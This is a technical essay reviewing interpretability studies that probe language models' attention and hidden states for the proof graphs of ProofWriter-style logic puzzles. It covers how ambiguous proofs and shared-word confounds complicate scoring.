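"Fiona is green" supports three later conclusions (young, smart and nice). Such a structure is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which arrows run from premises to conclusions, never loop, and can leave the same statement more than once. Zhong and colleagues' definition would allow rules to be nodes too, since every step has a rule among its premises. In their drawing of this example, however, only facts and conclusions are nodes, and the rules appear as edges. The two-step Erin proof then has two edges instead of the four it has when rules count as nodes.

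They train probes to predict three properties of the graph:

- **Depth** is a statement's place in the order, from 0 for "Fiona is cold" to 5 for "Fiona is nice". To calculate it, they count the edges on the longest path from the statement to the query and subtract this from the largest such count in the graph.
- **Distance** is the number of edges on the longest path between two statements. Between "Fiona is cold" and "Fiona is smart" it is 3.
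- **Adjacency** is 1 if an edge joins two statements and 0 if not. "Fiona is green" and "Fiona is nice" are adjacent, even though their distance is 4.

For each statement, such as "Fiona is red", the researchers append it to the theory and average the hidden states over the statement's tokens. The probes read the resulting vector, *z*. The input doesn't include the query unless the query is the appended statement, so the model isn't solving the puzzle when the probes read its hidden states. Those states may reflect how "Fiona is red" relates to the theory, for instance how many steps separate it from a stated fact. They can't show that the model would derive "Fiona is red" while deciding whether Fiona is nice.

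All three probes are linear and very small. The depth probe gives each statement a score, *w* · *z*, where *w* is a list of trained weights. Whenever statement *u* is one level deeper than statement *v* in the same proof, training reduces

log(1 + exp(−(score(*u*) − score(*v*)))),

which gets smaller as *u*'s score rises above *v*'s. The probe therefore learns to rank statements, and the absolute size of the scores doesn't matter. The other two probes take the difference between two statements' vectors, number by number and ignoring the sign, and turn it into a predicted distance or a probability that an edge exists. Since they ignore the sign, they can't tell which statement comes first.

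The final step combines the predictions into a graph. The statement with the highest depth score becomes the end of the proof. Every other statement gets its most probable outgoing edge. Any remaining pair also gets an edge if its predicted distance is low enough and its probability is high enough. Zhong and colleagues choose these two thresholds on separate puzzles. Edges always run towards the statement with the higher depth score, so the graph can't contain a loop.

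### How much of the graph follows from the order alone?

Most of the experiments are on Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Zhong and colleagues compare its results with three baselines:

- The node-only baseline removes the theory, so the model reads "Fiona is red" on its own.
- The bag-of-words baseline replaces the hidden states with features of the words that occur.
- The shuffled-label baseline keeps the hidden states but randomly reassigns the gold depths, distances and edges before training the probe.

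The full method did best on all three properties. The node-only baseline recovered some signal, bag-of-words recovered less, and the probes recovered almost none when the labels were shuffled. Zhong and colleagues report the scores only in charts and describe this ranking in the text. The ranking indicates that the probes depend on the model having read the theory and aren't flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. However, none of the three baselines could chain rules together from the text alone.

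Another useful comparison comes from the graphs themselves. Zhong and colleagues count how often an edge joins two statements in the test set, depending on how far apart they are in depth:

| Difference in depth | Pairs of statements | Pairs with an edge | Share with an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,026 | 5,425 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 4,816 | 518 | 10.8% |
| 3 | 3,575 | 365 | 10.2% |
| 4 | 2,342 | 202 | 8.6% |
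| 5 | 1,145 | 88 | 7.7% |

A method that uses only the depth of each statement, and draws an edge between every two statements one level apart, would recover most of the graph. Of its 6,026 edges, 5,425 would be right, for a precision of 90%. The table has 6,598 real edges, so recall would be 82% and F1 would be 0.86.

This matters for Zhong and colleagues' main conclusion that reasoning in language models is "not purely sequential". The edges that make these proofs more than chains are mostly those that span more than one level, like the edge from "green" to "nice". Only 18% of the edges in the table are this long, so a probe could miss all of them and still reconstruct the graphs rather well.

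Zhong and colleagues do examine the long edges separately, but they rescale the results so that each group's worst layer is 0 and its best is 1. They measure adjacency by average precision, which rewards a probe for ranking pairs with an edge above pairs without one. Rescaling makes sense because random guessing would score about 0.90 on this measure for neighbouring levels but only 0.08 for statements five levels apart. However, the rescaled results show only which layer is best for finding long edges, not how well the probe finds them there. It is somewhat reassuring that, in a worked example, the reconstruction at layer 22 of Qwen3-14B recovers five of a proof's six edges, including the longest, though by layer 28 it no longer recovers the longest.

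### Where in the network the proof appears

Both studies also examine at which layer the proof becomes readable. Hou and colleagues give the classifier the attention from the first layer only, then from the first two, and so on. For the four-example LLaMA, the selection score stops improving at layer 2, while the height score keeps rising until the middle layers. The classifier needs very few layers to recognise facts at height 0 and more to recognise rules at height 1. Hou and colleagues conclude that LLaMA first identifies the useful statements and then works out how they fit together.

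Layer 2 is very early for a model to have identified the statements a proof needs, since doing so by logic requires some of the deduction to be done first. Matching words might identify many of them, however, because the name in "Erin is rough" also occurs in S1 and the adjective in S2. An early plateau is at least as consistent with word matching as with the first stage of a reasoning process.

Zhong and colleagues probe each layer separately. Depth, distance and adjacency are hard to recover from the first few layers, easiest to recover from a broad range of middle layers, and slightly harder to recover towards the end. The other Qwen3 models and models from other families show the same pattern. This is compatible with the earlier result, because both studies find that information about the proof's structure builds up until the middle of the network. The LLaMA study was unlikely to detect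 a decline in the late layers, because its classifier always has access to the earlier layers too. LLaMA could do without attention in its top 13 layers, so it must have gathered nearly everything it needed from the theory by layer 19.

Within the middle layers, the depth probe is most accurate for shallow statements in earlier layers and for deep statements in later ones. We would expect this pattern if the model derived "green", then "young", then "smart" in successive layers. But the pattern is based on average error, so it could partly reflect how a weak probe guesses. A probe that assigned depth 1 to every statement would look very accurate on statements of depth 1. In an early version of the worked example, the probe does assign similar depths to all of Qwen3-14B's statements at layer 7.

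Other research makes the step-by-step interpretation more plausible. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on how models handle questions that need several steps, including some where the model must recall an intermediate person or thing before answering. Biran and colleagues found that early layers identify this intermediate and later layers use it. Many wrong answers occurred because the model identified it too late, and re-running part of the computation could correct them. This is stronger evidence than a layer profile because changing the computation changed the answer. However, the facts in those questions come from the model's memory, whereas in ProofWriter they come from the prompt.

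### Do higher recovery scores go with better answers?

If a model relies on the structure that a probe recovers, it should do better on puzzles where the recovery works. Hou and colleagues tested this with 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 ProofWriter puzzles each. For each sample, they calculated both rescaled scores and the accuracy of LLaMA when prompted with four examples. The correlation with accuracy was 0.71 for height but only 0.27 for selection. The two scores were almost uncorrelated with each other.

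Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in accuracy that each score could account for, about half for height and 7.5% for selection. The height result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found, because harder puzzles in some samples could lower both accuracy and the height score. It is also odd that height tracks accuracy better than selection does, since the height score only requires telling facts from rules. One would expect a model to go wrong mainly when it attends to the wrong statements, which is what selection measures.

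In a second test, Hou and colleagues negated one distractor in each puzzle (for example, "That Bob is kind is false"), which should not change the answer. Accuracy fell by around 10% where the height score was below 0.7 and rose by about 4% where it was high. They interpret this as the model being more robust when it encodes the gold tree. The fall is large enough to take seriously, but a 4% gain from altering an irrelevant sentence is hard to explain as better reasoning, and it gives some idea of how much the results vary by chance.

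Zhong and colleagues found a weaker connection. They had the model write out an answer to each puzzle and sorted the puzzles by whether the answer was correct, incorrect or unfinished. Recovery scores were slightly higher for correct answers, most clearly for the order of the statements and for identifying the last one. But the groups overlapped so much that the score for a single puzzle is a poor guide to whether the model solved it. The researchers conclude that a recoverable graph is not enough for a correct answer. The connection may be weaker partly because the hidden states and the answer come from separate runs of the model, and the model saw the query only in the run that produced the answer.

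Later experiments probed the model while it was writing, at set points up to 8,192 tokens into the answer. For several variants of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, the edge F1 rose before the share of finished correct answers did, and variants with a higher F1 ended up solving more puzzles. The match was closest on ProofWriter. This time the probe and the answer came from the same run, but the model was also writing down its reasoning. Once it has written "Fiona is green, so she is young", a probe that reads the hidden states over these words can use that written step of the proof, whatever the model computed beforehand.

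Model size affected recovery more than training style did. Within the Qwen3 family, recovery improved up to about 8 billion parameters and then levelled off. Among the 4-billion-parameter models, the versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length did only slightly better than the base model. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models acquire the structure during pretraining, and that later training mostly affects how they write their answers.

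### What the two studies claim

| | Hou and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters |
| What the probe reads | Attention from the query to each statement | Hidden states over a statement placed after the theory |
| Model sees the query | Yes | Not in the main experiments |
| Probe has to deal with distractors | Yes, in selection | No |
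| Length of the proofs | 0 or 1 step | Several steps |
| Baselines | Same network with random weights | Statement without theory; bag of words; shuffled labels |

Hou and colleagues write that, in many cases, the model carries out multi-step reasoning internally. That claim is too strong for LLaMA on ProofWriter, because none of the proofs they tested has more than one step. The results are equally compatible with a model that works through long proofs internally and one that can only combine a fact and a rule.

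Zhong and colleagues start from the claim that a linear probe can recover properties of the proof graph from a model's hidden states. Their evidence supports this for the order of the statements, in proofs long enough to make the result interesting. The paper's later title, *LLMs Think with DAGs*, makes a stronger claim. To conclude that a model thinks with the graph, one would want to see it produce the intermediate conclusions itself, but in the main experiments the researchers write them out for it.

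We can't tell from these results how well the hidden-state probes would do on a Qwen3 model with random weights, or how well a classifier that sees only the words would do at LLaMA's selection task. The missing random-weights baseline could matter considerably, because the attention probe reached 62 with random weights alone on the theories with four statements.

### Changing the model to see whether the answer changes

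Because a model might encode a proof without using it, Hou and colleagues ran an experiment to check, but on a different model and task. They trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to output the *k*-th smallest of 16 numbers, with a separate copy for each *k* from 1 to 8. They treat this task as having two stages, first finding the *k* smallest numbers and then taking the largest of those. The trained copies were right at least 91% of the time, and the rescaled scores were much higher than for LLaMA, at 77 to 94 for selection and 88 to 98 for height.

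They then removed attention heads from the trained copies. Some heads focus on numbers of a particular rank, such as the smallest, wherever they occur in the list, while others focus on particular positions, whatever number is there. Removing the 10% of heads most focused on rank caused a large drop in accuracy, but removing the 40% most focused on position made little difference. Hou and colleagues conclude that their scores are causally related to the model's performance and that the model follows the tree.

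The experiment shows that attention to rank is necessary, but not that the model follows the tree rather than some other method. Any method of finding the third-smallest number requires some sensitivity to size, including methods that don't go through the two stages, so removing the rank heads would break them all. For LLaMA on ProofWriter, the only comparable step was switching off attention in whole layers, which shows the layers where the model needs attention but not what it uses that attention for.

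On the same task, a model can have a high selection score, meaning that its attention favours the relevant items, and still get most answers wrong. GPT-2 without the extra training got none of the answers right, yet its selection score reached 26 for *k* = 7. When Hou and colleagues trained copies on lists of 64 numbers and made the task harder by raising *k* to 32, accuracy fell to around 15%. The height score dropped to zero at about *k* = 20, while the selection score stayed above 30. They interpret this as the second stage failing before the first.

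Zhong and colleagues intervene on hidden states while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes its answer. They find the words where the model mentions steps of the proof, shift the hidden states over these words slightly in the direction that brings the probes' predictions closer to the gold graph, and then let the model continue. This acts on the very information that the probes read, unlike removing whole heads. But calculating the shift requires the gold proof, so an improvement in the answers could come from information about the solution that the shift passes on. The fairest comparison would be a shift of the same size towards a wrong proof.

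Pan and colleagues describe how Brinkmann and colleagues worked out the procedure a small transformer had learned for finding paths through trees. The model starts at the goal and works backwards, climbing one level of the tree per layer. It handles parts of the path in parallel, using certain tokens as working memory. When it runs out of layers, it falls back on looking one step ahead.

If LLaMA worked backwards on the Erin puzzle, it would start from "Erin is rough", look for a rule that leads there, and find the rule (S2) before the fact (S1). Hou and colleagues found that a classifier could label the fact correctly at an earlier layer than the rule. This does not rule out working backwards, because the model may use a statement at a different point from where a classifier can first label it.

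## Is the annotated proof the only one the model could have used?

Working backwards changes the order in which a model finds the steps of a proof, but not the steps themselves. A model could also reach the right answer through different steps. In the Erin puzzle, it could apply S2 and then S3 to Erin, as in the gold proof, or first merge the two rules into "cold people are white" and then apply that to her.

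Both routes are valid, take two steps and use S1, S2 and S3. Hou and colleagues write the first as S1→S2→S3 and the second as S2→S3→S1, so the two routes share only the edge S2→S3. If a model took the second route and a probe read it perfectly, the probe would get an edge F1 of 0.5 and a proof accuracy of 0 when scored against the first.

Hou and colleagues left out proofs deeper than one step because of this ambiguity. The copy of LLaMA they trained on ProofWriter scored 100% on queries of depth 2 and 3, so they had to exclude puzzles that the model could solve and that would have been most informative about multi-step reasoning.

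### The proofs that ProofWriter lists

ProofWriter does list more than one proof for some queries. Suppose the Erin theory had two more statements:

- S6: Erin is blue.
- S7: If someone is blue then they are rough.

Erin is now rough for two reasons, so the dataset would list two proofs, one from S1, S2 and S3 and one from S6, S7 and S3. Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021) introduced *multiPRover*, a follow-up to PRover that generates several proofs per query, and found that up to 13% of the queries in a RuleTaker set have more than one proof. Proofs of the same query tend to overlap. In about 75% of the queries with four proofs, all four share at least one statement and one edge, as both proofs here share S3.

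The proof with the merged rule can never appear in ProofWriter's list. Tafjord and colleagues define a proof as a graph in which every edge runs from a fact to a rule that uses it, or from a rule to the fact that follows. Merging S2 and S3 derives a rule from two other rules, which this definition doesn't allow. ProofWriter's list of "all" proofs of a query therefore includes only those that apply one rule at a time to known facts.

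The same goes for PrOntoQA. According to *LAMBADA* (2022), which tests a method of reasoning backwards from the query, a search in PrOntoQA typically has several paths, only one of which leads to the proof. The other paths are dead ends, so they aren't alternative proofs. But a reasoner can still produce a second proof by combining "each cat is a carnivore" with "every carnivore is not herbivorous" before it considers Fae. The number of proofs depends on the calculus, the set of inference rules that a reasoner may use.

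### Steps that occur in every proof

Juran and colleagues measure what a puzzle requires under a stated calculus. They use "planted structure" for the proof from which a generator builds the puzzle, and "realised structure" for what all of the puzzle's proofs have in common. They define a step as an inference rule together with its premises and conclusion, so reaching "Erin is rough" from S1 and S2 is a different step from reaching it from S6 and S7.

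A step is mandatory if it occurs in every proof of the query. If P(C) is the set of all proofs under a calculus C, the mandatory steps M(C) are the intersection of those proofs:

M(C) = ⋂ P(C).

One can find the mandatory steps from any one proof, since they occur in every proof, by removing its steps one at a time and checking whether the query can still be derived. In the theory with S6 and S7, the step from "Erin is cold" to "Erin is rough" is optional because the route through "blue" remains without it, while the step from "Erin is rough" to "Erin is white" is mandatory because removing it leaves no proof.

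What happens if the calculus gains an inference rule? Every existing proof remains valid and new ones may join it, so the intersection can shrink but never grow. For a calculus C and a larger one C′,

C ⊆ C′ implies M(C′) ⊆ M(C).

A step that is optional under one calculus is therefore optional under every richer one, but a mandatory step may become optional when another rule is added. For example, the proof of the FOLIO puzzle about James applies if-then premises in reverse, which logicians call modus tollens. Juran and colleagues note that modus tollens is never mandatory if the calculus also has contraposition, which turns "if A then B" into "if not B then not A". A reasoner could contrapose each of these premises and apply it forwards.

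### How a chain of five steps gets 42 proofs

The effect can be large. One of Juran and colleagues' examples has the fact *a*, the five rules *a*→*b*, *b*→*c*, *c*→*d*, *d*→*e* and *e*→*f*, and the query *f*. The planted proof applies modus ponens five times. All five steps are mandatory if modus ponens is the only inference rule.

The rule of hypothetical syllogism merges "if A then B" and "if B then C" into "if A then C". Adding it gives the query 42 minimal proofs, which are proofs that fail if any step is missing. Each still has five steps and uses all six premises, but no step occurs in all 42, so the number of mandatory steps drops from five to zero.

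To see where the 42 comes from, write the six premises in a row. Every step combines two neighbours into one, so it takes five steps to get from six items to one. A proof is then a way of bracketing the row in pairs. For a chain of *n* rules, the number of ways is the Catalan number

(2*n*)! / (*n*! × (*n*+1)!).

| Rules in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal proofs | 1 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 42 |

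The Erin puzzle has two proofs because it has two rules. A chain with one rule has only one proof, so merging was not a problem for the one-step puzzles that Hou and colleagues kept.

The bracketing also shows how little these proofs have in common. The five steps of the planted proof occur in 14, 5, 4, 5 and 14 of the 42 proofs. These counts add up to 42, so a proof drawn at random contains, on average, one of the five planted steps. A probe could therefore read a valid proof from a model and still recover only one planted step, though there is no reason to think that a model chooses at random.

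Juran and colleagues call a puzzle like this chain re-routed, meaning that it has no mandatory step but all of its proofs use the same premises. In an over-determined puzzle, different sets of premises lead to the answer. If the Erin theory also stated that Erin is blue, that blue people are young and that young people are white, the query would have two proofs with no premise in common. The chain would no longer be re-routed if the calculus lacked hypothetical syllogism, but an over-determined puzzle stays over-determined in any complete calculus because over-determination is a property of the premises. We know which statements a valid proof of a re-routed puzzle needs but not how it combines them, and for an over-determined puzzle we know neither.

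### What the audit found

Juran and colleagues applied these measures to several existing datasets. One is FLD×2, a synthetic dataset with more kinds of inference rules than ProofWriter. The last row of the table shows puzzles they generated themselves. All figures except the sample sizes are averages or shares.

| Dataset | Sample | Stated depth or planted steps | Steps in the smallest proof | Mandatory steps | Puzzles with no mandatory step |
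|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 300 | 5 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 400 | 5 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% |
| Juran and colleagues' own puzzles | 400 | 13.31 | 13.31 | 13.31 | 0% |

FLD×2 counts applying a general statement to an individual as a separate step, but the audit does not. Without those steps, the stated depth of 5 would be 4.35, still more than twice the number of mandatory steps. The average depth-5 puzzle has 3.56 minimal proofs. The audit leaves out about 35% of depth-5 puzzles because its calculus can't derive their answers, for instance when a proof starts from a temporary assumption.

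In every FLD×2 puzzle in the audit, the gold proof's premises are the only minimal set that yields the answer. The gold proof is therefore a good guide to which statements a reasoner needs, though it is a poor guide to the order in which the reasoner combines them.

Juran and colleagues describe ProofWriter's depth as "forced", since 94% of the smallest proof at depth 5 is mandatory. They criticize the dataset for its many unused facts and few rule patterns. Their description of the depth as forced seems at first to contradict Hou and colleagues, who gave up on deeper ProofWriter proofs because they are ambiguous.

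The explanation is in the calculus, which Juran and colleagues describe in an appendix. They convert each ProofWriter theory into a ground Horn program, in which every rule has one or more conditions and a single conclusion, and each name gets its own copy of the rule. For example, S2 becomes "if Erin is cold then Erin is rough", with a separate copy for Bob. The only permitted operation is to apply a rule when all its conditions are met, so the program can't merge S2 with S3. Both steps of the Erin proof are therefore mandatory under this calculus, but neither would be if merging were allowed.

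Each paper's claim is correct for the kind of reasoner it describes. Hou and colleagues had already removed all puzzles with more than one annotated proof, so every step in the remaining proofs was necessary under ProofWriter's rules. They still excluded the puzzles with deeper proofs, because a language model doesn't have to follow those rules.

The comparison between 4.74 for ProofWriter and 2.08 for FLD×2 therefore needs some care. Of the two audits, only the one for FLD×2 allows hypothetical syllogism. This is reasonable if the aim is to judge each dataset by rules close to its own, since FLD×2's gold proofs also use hypothetical syllogism. But a model that can merge rules this way in one dataset can presumably do it in the other.

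Allowing merging in the audit could only lower the 4.74 or leave it unchanged, but Juran and colleagues don't report the new figure. For a simple chain of five rules, the figure would be zero. The fall would be smaller where rules have two conditions, because hypothetical syllogism can't merge the rule "If someone is green and red then they are nice" with a rule that concludes someone is red. When Juran and colleagues added rules that fuse two steps into one, the average number of mandatory steps fell from 11.1 to 8.7, while the ranking of the puzzles stayed much the same. That fall is modest, but fusing pairs of steps is a more limited change than letting a reasoner merge a whole chain in any order.

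### Counting premises instead of steps

For datasets whose logic doesn't fit any of their calculi, Juran and colleagues have a solver find every minimal set of premises that still yields the answer. This requires logical formulas, but they don't have to decide what counts as a proof step.

In the corrected version of FOLIO, an answer needs 4.1 of the 6.6 premises on average, and 93% of the problems have only one minimal set of premises. For the query about James's time management, that set is P2 to P5. A reasoner can work back from James's lack of promotion chances one premise at a time, or first merge P2, P3 and P4 into "employees who are good at time management have more chances of promotion". Both routes need the same four premises. FOLIO has no gold proofs, but probing studies can use the corrected formulas to identify which premises an answer needs, though not which steps the reasoner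 takes.

ProverQA is less suitable because some of its chains of reasoning cite premises they don't need. A theorem prover has verified the answers and the chains, and the cited premises are always enough to reach the conclusion. But a smaller set would be enough in 8% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 54% of the hard ones. If a model doesn't use a superfluous premise, a probe that reads the model correctly will omit it too and lose recall. This would happen most often on the hard problems, where a researcher might wrongly conclude from a low score that the model had failed to reason.

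Proofs for the same query can even differ in which premises they use. LogicGraph is a dataset designed to have several proofs per query, and its largest problems have no premise that every proof needs.

### Building puzzles whose every step is mandatory

The simplest way to get unambiguous puzzles would be to generate them as usual and keep only those whose planted steps are all mandatory. This works for short proofs, but at 30 steps only 5% of the puzzles in propositional logic pass. Removing distractors doesn't help, because the shortcut is often inside the planted proof, as in the five-step chain.

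Juran and colleagues therefore wrote a generator, PROOFPLANT, that avoids shortcuts as it builds the proof:

1. The researcher requests an answer and specifies the steps that the proof should have, for example which inference rules it should use.
2. The program starts from the query and works backwards. It picks an inference rule that could yield the query, then rules that could yield the premises of that step, and so on.
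3. Before it adds a step, the program checks a list of patterns with known shortcuts. One entry is a modus ponens that takes its fact from another modus ponens, since hypothetical syllogism offers a way around it. The list for propositional logic has six entries.
4. The program fills in names and properties and adds any distractors. A solver then determines the answer.
5. The program tests whether every planned step is mandatory. If it finds a way around one of them, it adds the general pattern behind the shortcut to its list and tries again.

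This method succeeds on 99 to 100% of requests for proofs of 20 to 60 steps, both in propositional logic and in a simple logic with "all" and "no". Each puzzle comes with a certificate that lists the proof and its mandatory steps, and a program that shares no code with the generator can check the certificate.

Here is one of the resulting puzzles, slightly reworded:

- Nora is happy or Kenji is calm.
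- Jonas studies law.
- If Tara drinks tea, then Grace is busy.
- Grace is not busy.
- If Jonas studies law, then the following holds: if Tara doesn't drink tea, Nora is not happy and Bob is tired.
- Query: Kenji is calm.

Since Grace is not busy, Tara doesn't drink tea. Since Jonas studies law, the conditional inside the fifth premise holds. Together, these two results imply that Nora is not happy and Bob is tired. It follows that Nora is not happy, and so Kenji must be calm. All five steps are required, and this is the only minimal proof. Hypothetical syllogism is also available, but it can't be applied here because no conditional's consequent is the antecedent of another.

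This solution limits which puzzles the generator can produce. If the calculus includes hypothetical syllogism, the generator can't produce any puzzle with a chain of modus ponens, which rules out the Erin puzzle and much of ProofWriter. The generator also leaves out every other puzzle that has several proofs, so a probe that does well on the generated puzzles may do worse when more than one proof is available to the model. The guarantee holds only for the stated calculus, and a model might use a rule outside that calculus.

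There is some evidence that mandatory steps matter to actual models. Juran and colleagues gave 407 of their true-or-false puzzles to several language models and compared accuracy by the number of mandatory steps:

| Model | 1–3 steps | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 89% | 40% | 13% | 10% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

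Longer texts only partly explain the fall in accuracy for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Among puzzles with fewer than 15 premises, its accuracy still drops from 58% for proofs of up to 7 steps to 17% for proofs of 13 or more. This suggests that the number of proof steps reflects some of the work the model has to do. It doesn't show that the model's activations contain the individual steps. We also can't tell from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's perfect scores how it reached its answers.

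### Scoring a probe when several proofs are valid

Suppose a model solves the Erin puzzle by merging S2 and S3, and a probe reads both of its steps correctly. The result depends entirely on the answer key:

| Answer key | Score of the correct reading |
|---|---|
| Steps of the gold proof | 0 of 2 |
| Premises of the gold proof | 3 of 3 |
| Mandatory steps, one rule at a time | 0 of 2 |
| Mandatory steps, merging allowed | No steps to score |
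| Best match among ProofWriter's listed proofs | 0 of 2 |
| Best match among both valid proofs | 2 of 2 |

A mismatch with the annotated proof is weak evidence that a model failed to reason, unless the researcher has ruled out other valid proofs.

Scoring premises is the safest option for re-routed puzzles, because the answer key is the same whatever route the model takes. Hou and colleagues' selection task already works this way, so they could have kept the deeper proofs for that task and excluded them only from the height task, which depends on the order of the steps. But a list of premises doesn't show whether the model ever derived "Erin is rough", which is usually what a researcher most wants to know.

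Scoring only the mandatory steps, which every proof contains, retains more of the structure. The probe gets credit for finding these steps, and optional steps don't affect its score. On ProofWriter at depth 5, this leaves an average of 4.74 steps per puzzle to score if the model applies one rule at a time. If the researcher allows for the model merging steps, fewer remain, and on a simple chain none do.

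The third option is to compare the probe's graph *G* with every valid proof *P* and keep the best result:

score(*G*) = max over *P* of F1(*G*, *P*).

PRover's evaluation does this on an all-or-nothing basis. Because multiPRover outputs a set of proofs, Saha and colleagues had to decide which prediction to compare with which gold proof. In training, they try to choose the pairing with the smallest total error.

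Training a probe raises a similar problem. Tafjord and colleagues train their own system on one proof per query, picked at random from the shortest. Probe labels chosen this way may mark S2 as "used" in one puzzle and "unused" in another, even though the model treats both puzzles alike. Training on every proof as a separate example isn't a good solution either. When Saha and colleagues trained PRover this way and had it output several proofs per query, its proof precision was only 34%.

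Best-match scoring also needs a complete list of proofs and a probe that can represent them. Zhong and colleagues' hidden-state probe could not detect the merged route because it receives only conclusions from the gold proof, such as "Erin is rough", and never "cold people are white".

But a complete list makes guessing easier. On the five-step chain, a program that drew one of the 42 proofs at random, without looking at the model, would get 20% of the planted steps right on average. It would get 100% every time if it were scored against the best match in the full list. A high best-match score therefore shows that the probe's output is a valid proof, but not that the proof came from the model. To measure the model's contribution, a researcher would need to score a baseline, such as a copy of the model with random weights, against the same list.

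## Can shared words alone reveal the proof?

A program that doesn't use a language model can also do much better than random guessing. In the Erin puzzle, it can find the whole gold proof just by looking for repeated words.

### Following shared words from the query

Every statement in the puzzle has two content words, which are the words left after removing small ones such as "if", "someone" and "is". S1 has "Erin" and "cold", S2 has "cold" and "rough", and S3 has "rough" and "white". Two statements that share a content word have lexical overlap.

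The query, "Erin is white", shares "Erin" with S1 and "white" with S3. S2 shares "cold" with S1 and "rough" with S3. S4 and S5, which are about Bob and kindness, share words only with each other. Following shared words from the query therefore returns exactly S1, S2 and S3. It also returns the two edges of the proof as Saha and colleagues draw it, between S1 and S2 and between S2 and S3, with no extra edge because S1 and S3 share no words.

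This works so well because the distractors have nothing to do with Erin or with being white. Suppose the theory had two more statements (different from the S6 and S7 used earlier):

- S6: If someone is round then they are white.
- S7: Erin is blue.

Neither S6 nor S7 helps to prove the query, because nobody is round and no rule applies to blue people, but both share a word with it. Four statements now overlap with the query (S1, S3, S6 and S7), and only two of them are in the gold proof, so precision is 1/2. Recall is 2/3 because the proof's third statement, S2, contains neither "Erin" nor "white". Following the links all the way adds S2 and raises recall to 1, but S6 and S7 remain, so precision is only 3/5.

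The ProofWriter theory about Charlie gives similar results. Its query is "Charlie is quiet", and the gold proof uses five of the eight statements. Two facts mention Charlie and one rule mentions "quiet", and all three are in the proof. Following shared words further brings in an irrelevant fact about Erin, along with every other statement except "Dave is white".

| Theory | Statements that overlap with the query | All statements reached through shared words |
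|---|---|---|
| Erin, five statements | Precision 1, recall 2/3 | Precision 1, recall 1 |
| Erin, seven statements | Precision 1/2, recall 2/3 | Precision 3/5, recall 1 |
| Charlie, eight statements | Precision 1, recall 3/5 | Precision 5/7, recall 1 |

Most ProofWriter theories are larger than this and draw on a small vocabulary, so the links soon reach almost everything. Juran and colleagues report that 85–90% of the facts in the dataset's theories are never used. If the links reached every fact, precision on facts would be only 10–15%.

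Overlap with the query is more useful, especially when the proof is short. If a single rule that covers anyone proves the query, the proof's facts are about the person in the query, and the rule's conclusion is the property in the query. Every statement in the proof then overlaps with the query. In a chain of *n* such rules that starts from one fact, only that fact and the last rule do, so recall is

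2 / (*n* + 1).

This is 100% for one rule, 67% for two and 33% for five.

Hou and colleagues kept to proofs of at most one step, so overlap with the query had the best possible recall in their selection task. Their selection score fell on longer theories, as we would expect if the probe was tracking overlap, because a longer theory has more distractors about the same person or property. But selection gets harder for almost any method as the theory grows, so we can't conclude from the fall that the probe was tracking overlap. Deeper proofs would have been a better test, because they contain statements like S2 that the model needs but that share no word with the query.

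### Where matching words becomes deduction

One can't simply remove the word overlap, because applying a rule requires matching its condition to a fact. In the templated English of RuleTaker and ProofWriter, that means finding the same word in both. If S1 and S2 did not share the word "cold", S2 would not apply to Erin.

When every rule has one condition and there is no negation, matching words in the right direction is all there is to deduction. We can draw each rule as an arrow from its condition to its conclusion:

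- S2: cold → rough
- S3: rough → white
- S5: kind → green
- S6: round → white

S1 and S7 state that Erin is cold and blue. The query is true if a path of arrows leads from one of these properties to "white", and false (or unknown, in an open world) if none does. The only such path is cold → rough → white, which uses S1, S2 and S3. No arrow starts from "blue" and none leads to "round", so the proof uses neither S7 nor S6. The undirected search kept them because it linked any two statements that share a word, without checking whether one statement's conclusion is the other's condition.

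Rules that combine conditions or use "not" require more than a path. Charlie must be both big and young to be quiet, so the search has to reach both conditions. Another rule in that theory applies to people who are young and not kind. Charlie is young and kind, so a program that matched words but overlooked "not" would apply the rule to him by mistake.

A probe can therefore benefit from shared words in two ways. It can detect one-hop overlap with the query, which is a confound because it often goes together with being in the proof but takes no reasoning to detect. It can also detect directed matching, which is the inference itself. One-hop overlap favours S7, which contains "Erin", while directed matching favours S2, which the proof needs. A probe that consistently ranks statements like S2 above statements like S7 must be detecting more than one-hop overlap, even if its total score is modest.

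*Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) examines how models choose premises for syllogisms. It checks whether the terms of the conclusion also occur in the chosen premises, and treats this overlap as a sign of "a basic understanding of syllogistic rules" rather than as a shortcut. Overlap is a reasonable minimum requirement, since a syllogism can't establish anything about cats from premises that never mention them. But a model can meet this requirement without understanding how the premises fit together.

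The hidden-state probes of Zhong and colleagues are less exposed to one-hop overlap. In their example about Fiona, every statement they append to the theory contains her name and gives her a different property, so the words these statements share are not enough to establish that "Fiona is green" leads to "Fiona is young". A rule links the two, and either the model or some other process has to match the rule's condition and conclusion to the statements.

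### Why attention follows repeated words

Attention is particularly prone to the confound because some attention heads specialise in repetition. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mainly studies how GPT-2 small chooses the right name to complete a sentence, describes several "duplicate token heads" that attend from a name to its earlier occurrence. The researchers also gave the model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Two of these heads were among the three in the model that attended most strongly from each token to its earlier copy, so they respond to repetition even when there is nothing to reason about. Another head usually attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier occurrence.

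In the Erin puzzle, heads like these would attend from "Erin" in the query to "Erin" in S1, whether or not the model needs S1 to answer. They would do the same for S7. Averaging over heads, as Hou and colleagues do, dilutes this effect, but keeping only the strongest attention from any query token, instead of averaging over the query, gives a single repeated word more influence.

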